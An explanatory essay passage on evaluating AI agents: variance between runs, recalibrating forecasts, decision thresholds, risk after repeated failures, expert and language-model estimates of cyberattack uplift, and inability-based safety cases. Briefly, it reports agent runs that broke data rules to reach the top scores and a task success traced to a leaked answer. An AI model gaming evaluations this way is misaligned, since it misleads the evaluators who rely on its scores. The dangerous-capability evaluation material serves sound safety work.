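Choosing the best of three programs, after rejecting any that broke the rules on data, still typically improved the score by 0.0081. This was possible because a separate set of labelled flights showed which program was best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that the best scores need checking, because the ten runs out of 312 that broke the rules included the seven highest scores.

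How much results vary between runs depends on the tasks and agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations accounted for 39% of the variance in scores across three tasks, and the rest was variation between runs of the same configuration. On the 128 tasks in *Contain, Conform, Compare*, by contrast, the number of successes per task had a correlation of 0.92 between one session and another. An evaluator can run a small trial to see how much results vary on their own benchmark.

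The trial can also show where to use the remaining attempts. When the aim is a precise average, extra attempts help most on tasks with mixed results. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that this approach requires a pilot run or historical records, because nobody knows in advance which tasks' results will vary most. But for a dangerous task that the agent has never solved, the evaluator may need many more attempts to rule out a small chance of success, even if they add little precision to the average.

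Some questions require more varied test conditions rather than more tasks or attempts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably their rankings would hold up under different conditions. Reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, which should also hold in other scaffolds.

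They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10, because the benchmarks used too few scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of rankings across varied kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75. These are projections from a statistical model, but the direction makes sense, because repeating the same conditions can't show that a model does well only in one scaffold or on one benchmark.

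### Correcting the forecaster

Surprising results can change both the estimate for a task and how the forecaster makes later forecasts. After one success on task I, the forecaster might raise its estimate for that task from 10% to 25%, but this doesn't show that its other 10% forecasts should also rise to 25%. If agents have solved 50 of the 200 tasks it rated at 10%, however, it should probably give higher estimates to tasks it would otherwise rate at 10%, even those nobody has attempted.

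A common correction is Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration. It replaces a forecast p with a corrected forecast p′, where

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p)).

The numbers a and b are the ones that would have given the forecaster's past predictions the best logarithmic score. A positive a raises every forecast. If a is 0, a b below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a b above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, forecasts of 10% and 90% become 25% and 75%.

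The correction has slightly improved forecasts of world events. When Metaculus applied it to AI systems' forecasts from two quarters of its tournaments, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. In a test by Phan and colleagues on 177 past Metaculus questions, it improved a language-model system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. This beat the human crowd's 0.0952, but the crowd's forecasts had not been corrected, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

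Fitting the correction to a small set of tasks can make forecasts worse. The best fit to the ten invented results is a = 0.95 and b = 0.64, which improves the average Brier score from 0.206 to 0.164. But a and b were fitted to these same results, so some improvement was guaranteed. The correction also raises a 5% forecast, like the one for task J, to 28%.

Suppose an audit then finds that the success on task I came from a leaked answer. Regrading it as a failure changes the best fit to a = 0.40 and b = 1.17 and the corrected forecast for J to 4.5%, a sixfold change from a single grading error. With ten tasks, the standard error of b is about 0.45. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 200 independent tasks with a similar mix of forecasts, and more if the results depend on each other.

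With only a few dozen tasks, the forecaster can fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which still corrects forecasts that are generally too high or too low. It also helps to shrink the correction towards no change, as the evaluator shrinks the estimate for a single task. The forecaster should test the correction on tasks not used to fit it.

A correction fitted to an older model or a different benchmark can make the error worse. In Fradkin and Krishnan's tests on SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 gave itself a 63% chance of success on average and solved 81% of the tasks. Raising its log-odds by about 0.9 would have removed that gap. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues found that the related model GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 70% and solved 35%. The same correction would have raised that forecast to about 85%, even further from the actual 35%. The two tests also used different models, scaffolds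 and prompts, but such differences are likely whenever a forecaster applies last year's correction to this year's agent.

Correcting forecasts by a forecaster's past errors can mislead, partly because those errors reflect both the forecaster's habits and the progress of the models. If a forecaster underestimated the last three agents because each was much better than the one before, correcting for those errors assumes that the next agent will improve by as much. If the forecaster has since learned to expect faster progress, the correction will count that progress twice. Before correcting forecasts for a new agent, an evaluator can check them against the agent's results on a small random sample of tasks.

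The evaluator should record the original forecast, the corrected forecast and the revised estimate separately. If a success on one task helps determine the correction, and the evaluator then uses that success again to update the task's corrected forecast, it counts twice. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving the task out when fitting the correction applied to it. The forecaster's score can include a correction only if the forecaster set it before the run.

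## From pass rates to judgements of risk

After seven passes in ten attempts, the revised estimate for task I was 50%. This is too low for a company that wants to rely on the agent to find weaknesses in its customers' servers, but far too high for a safety team worried about attackers using the agent.

### One estimate, two decisions

Suppose someone has to choose between acting as if the agent will succeed and doing nothing. Acting brings a gain g if the agent succeeds and a loss l if it fails. With a success probability p, acting is better on average when

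p·g > (1 − p)·l, which means p > l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. For example, a company could use the agent in place of a human specialist. With invented costs, the company saves $500 if the agent finds the weakness in a server and expects to lose $4,500 if the agent misses it. The threshold is 4,500/5,000, or 90%, so the company should keep the specialist.

For the safety team, acting means adding a safeguard. The gain is the harm prevented, and the loss is the cost of an unnecessary safeguard. A gain 99 times the loss gives the 1% threshold from the earlier example, and the team should add the safeguard.

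An agent with a success probability between 1% and 90% is therefore too unreliable to work alone but capable enough to need safeguards. If the original 10% forecast is given the weight of five attempts, it would take 40 successes in a row to raise the estimate to 90%, or 45 failures in a row to lower it to 1%. Ten mixed results are enough for both decisions, even though they leave the success probability very uncertain.

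Checking the agent's work can lower the threshold. If the specialist also tests every server where the agent finds nothing, a miss costs only what it took to run the agent, say $20. The threshold then falls to 20/520, or about 4%, and the agent is worth using. This works because a successful break-in is easy to recognise. Other mistakes are harder to spot. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain errors that take a lot of effort to correct.

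### When the agent failed every time

Now suppose that the agent had failed task I in all 20 attempts. An evaluator without a forecast might start with a uniform prior, which treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the height of the curve at a success probability x is (n + 1)(1 − x)^n. Multiplying this by (1 − x)^m, the chance of m more failures, and adding up over all values of x gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is therefore

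m / (n + m + 1).

For 20 more attempts, that is 20/41, or 49%. Under this prior, an attacker who can try as often as the evaluator did has nearly an even chance of succeeding, even if the evaluator saw a thousand failures.

The average success probability after 20 failures is 1/22, or 4.5%. Treating that number as certain would give a 61% chance of at least one success in the next 20 attempts. The correct figure is lower because the agent may have almost no chance of solving the task, however many times it tries. If we start from the 10% forecast and give it the weight of five attempts, the chance after the same 20 failures is 26%, so a trustworthy forecast offers some reassurance.

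A cautious evaluator might use the 95% upper bound instead, which is 14% after 20 failures. At that success probability, 20 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so the next 20 would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Small chances add up in the same way. With a 3% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A safety team that wants to keep the total risk over 100 attempts below 1% needs a success probability below about 0.01% per attempt. To show this from test results alone, the team would need about 30,000 failures in a row, by the rule of three. AISI's security runs cost $10 on average, so this would cost $300,000 for one task.

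These calculations assume the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose an agent can always break into 3% of servers and never into the others. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen server have a 3% chance of success, the same as one attempt. But a single attempt on each of a hundred randomly chosen servers has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one.

Attackers can also learn from each failure and change the agent's instructions, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Defenders may notice the early attempts and block the rest. An evaluator can measure part of the effect of learning from failure by giving the agent notes from its failed attempts before it tries again.

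### From benchmark tasks to estimates of harm

Even with a precise success probability for MOTP, we wouldn't know how likely criminals are to succeed in a real attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the link between the two. The study, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, covered the part of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group develops and installs malware.

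The experts first saw professional forecasters' estimate that the group would succeed 25% of the time without a language model. They then read descriptions of five *Cybench* tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts split into two groups to discuss their answers, which they could then revise.

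The estimates rose from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models available at the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of *Cybench*. The best agents had solved 82% of the benchmark by the end of 2025, so the higher range is probably closer to the current situation.

In this small pilot, seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The two groups also reached different final estimates for a task that took the fastest human team about four hours, with 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that a model with such skills would greatly help criminals with little technical ability. The second thought that competition puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

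Running the agent more often on *Cybench* would not settle that disagreement. Better wording would have removed another source of error. The phrase "can solve" fits a success probability of 5% as well as one of 95%, and some experts assumed that the model could solve each task consistently while others assumed that it had solved it once.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach with BountyBench, a benchmark of real software weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked its 47 tasks by difficulty, chose one task to mark the limit of a model's ability, and asked experts to assume that the model could solve that task and every easier one. Real results did not follow the ranking this closely. One AI system solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and the researchers set its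 limit at task 14.

Setting the limit well below the hardest success keeps one unexpected result from determining the whole estimate. But experts would assume this system could solve twelve tasks it had not solved, and would overlook three harder ones it had solved. The models also had three attempts per task in the BountyBench results, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge makes them look slightly too capable. An evaluator who uses this method should also tell the experts about the harder successes, after confirming them with fresh attempts and an audit.

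### Language models in place of experts

Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their answers. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models, each told to answer as a specialist such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer.

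Nobody can check a model's estimate of malware risk directly, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on published benchmark results. They hid one agent's success rate, gave the panel the other agents' results and descriptions, and asked for the missing number. On BountyBench, they hid the rate for one agent on one type of task, such as repairing a weakness. Five simulated specialists answered once each, without discussion, and the forecast was the average of their answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The baseline predicts the average success rate of the remaining agents.

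| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| *Cybench* | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The baseline is easy to beat because it does not use the agent's identity. Most of the panels' advantage came from knowing the agents' names. When the panels had no names or descriptions, their forecasts correlated negatively with results on Cybench and CyberGym.

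The panels' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as is usual when forecasting a new model. The test measured forecasts of success rates over many tasks, so it doesn't show that such a panel could have predicted the result on task I.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware study. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human group by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The panel's agreement with one group doesn't show that either is right. Simulated specialists are also less varied than they seem. In a repeat of Barrett and colleagues' study, two specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same specialist played by two different models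 differed by 4.8. Using several models should therefore give a wider range of opinion than having one model play several specialists.

### A capability that experts expected after 2030

Experts can also be wrong about what models can already do. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

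Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. Later tests indicated that a model had already reached it by April 2025. These experts were therefore wrong about the timing by at least five years, but the conditional estimate was still usable. Anyone who accepted the experts' judgement and the test result should have immediately raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Nobody can check the 1.5% itself, and answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. People who run such surveys can still avoid the timing error by testing current models first and showing the experts the results.

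### Arguments that an agent is unable to cause harm

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to do serious damage. This is called an inability argument, and it can form part of a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Murray and colleagues cite a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for such an argument about cyberattacks. In outline, an inability argument works like this:

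1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability, such as breaking into well-defended servers.
2. Any agent with that ability could also solve certain easier test tasks.
3. The evaluators tried hard to get the agent to solve those tasks, and it failed.
4. The agent therefore lacks the ability.

If MOTP is one of the test tasks, the agent's success on task I makes step 3 false. This success does not show that the agent can cause the harm, because the test tasks are easier than a real attack. The conclusion may still be true, but the developer needs new support for it, either from harder tasks that the agent fails or from safeguards that would stop an attacker.

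Developers can prepare for this by choosing test tasks that are much easier than a harmful attack. The first unexpected success is then a warning while the model is probably still safe. If the only test task is nearly as hard as the attack, the first success may come too late. Whichever tasks they choose, a few failed attempts by the model are not enough for step 3, since attackers can try many times.

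An inability argument can also cover models that do not exist yet. When METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it included models that developers might build over the following six months, and set an upper limit on their risk by extrapolating trends in capability. METR had concluded in its earlier assessment of GPT-5 that further incremental development was very unlikely to produce the dangerous abilities it was assessing without a dramatic break in the trend. If the pace of progress doubles, six months of expected progress takes only three months, so such an argument needs an expiry date and a plan to check the trend before then.

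METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was roughly such a doubling, but it may not apply to real work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the underlying index uses easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't judge how serious these problems are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, citing trade secrets.

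Karnofsky gives a more general reason for caution. AI systems once had obvious, lasting limitations, such as failing to recognise objects in pictures, but by January 2025 many prominent claims about what they could not do had quickly proved false. This record doesn't refute any particular argument that a system lacks a capability, but it suggests that developers should repeat the tests often.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

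Inability arguments rest on the assumption that an agent which fails a test would also fail at the real task. People who rely on agents often assume that success on a benchmark will carry over to their own work. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

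The ratios are less certain than they look because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons for these agents, which METR had not measured, from a general index of model ability. He used a rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. He also adjusted his figure for OpenAI to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

The two kinds of horizon also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that someone familiar with the work could be up to ten times as fast. If so, this difference alone could reduce the remaining gaps to factors of about three and four.

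Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. But OpenAI reports large gains on longer tasks since March. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from a straight line in log-odds through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
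| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% estimates extend far below the range of the data, so small errors in the success rates would change them a lot. But they show how both descriptions could be right. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% horizon is the relevant measure for a manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Longer tasks matter more to someone worried about misuse, because an agent with a 35% chance of success has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

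Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Naam and argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every METR task, none of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few punish mistakes severely. Lee adds that real goals can change during the work and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

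These differences are good reasons to distrust benchmark horizon lengths as a measure of real work. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, though, because OpenAI's data show the same general pattern as the benchmark, in which success is lower on longer tasks and improves over time. The differences also matter less for some dangerous tasks. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked and can try again, much as on a benchmark, although a mistake may alert the defender.

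Benchmark horizons can also understate what agents can do. The web browser and C compiler that Cotra mentioned were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. These results don't contradict Naam's findings about ordinary research, because both jobs had unusually clear specifications.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses a chart by Naam to answer a critic who had extrapolated benchmark trends, and prefers to judge AI by market indicators. Revenue is useful evidence of whether customers can rely on agents, but poor evidence of danger, because an agent that completes an attack once in fifty attempts may be dangerous and still have no commercial value.

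Benchmarks are probably least informative about work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A company that wants to delegate such work will therefore need to try the agent on its own tasks and have its own experts judge the results.
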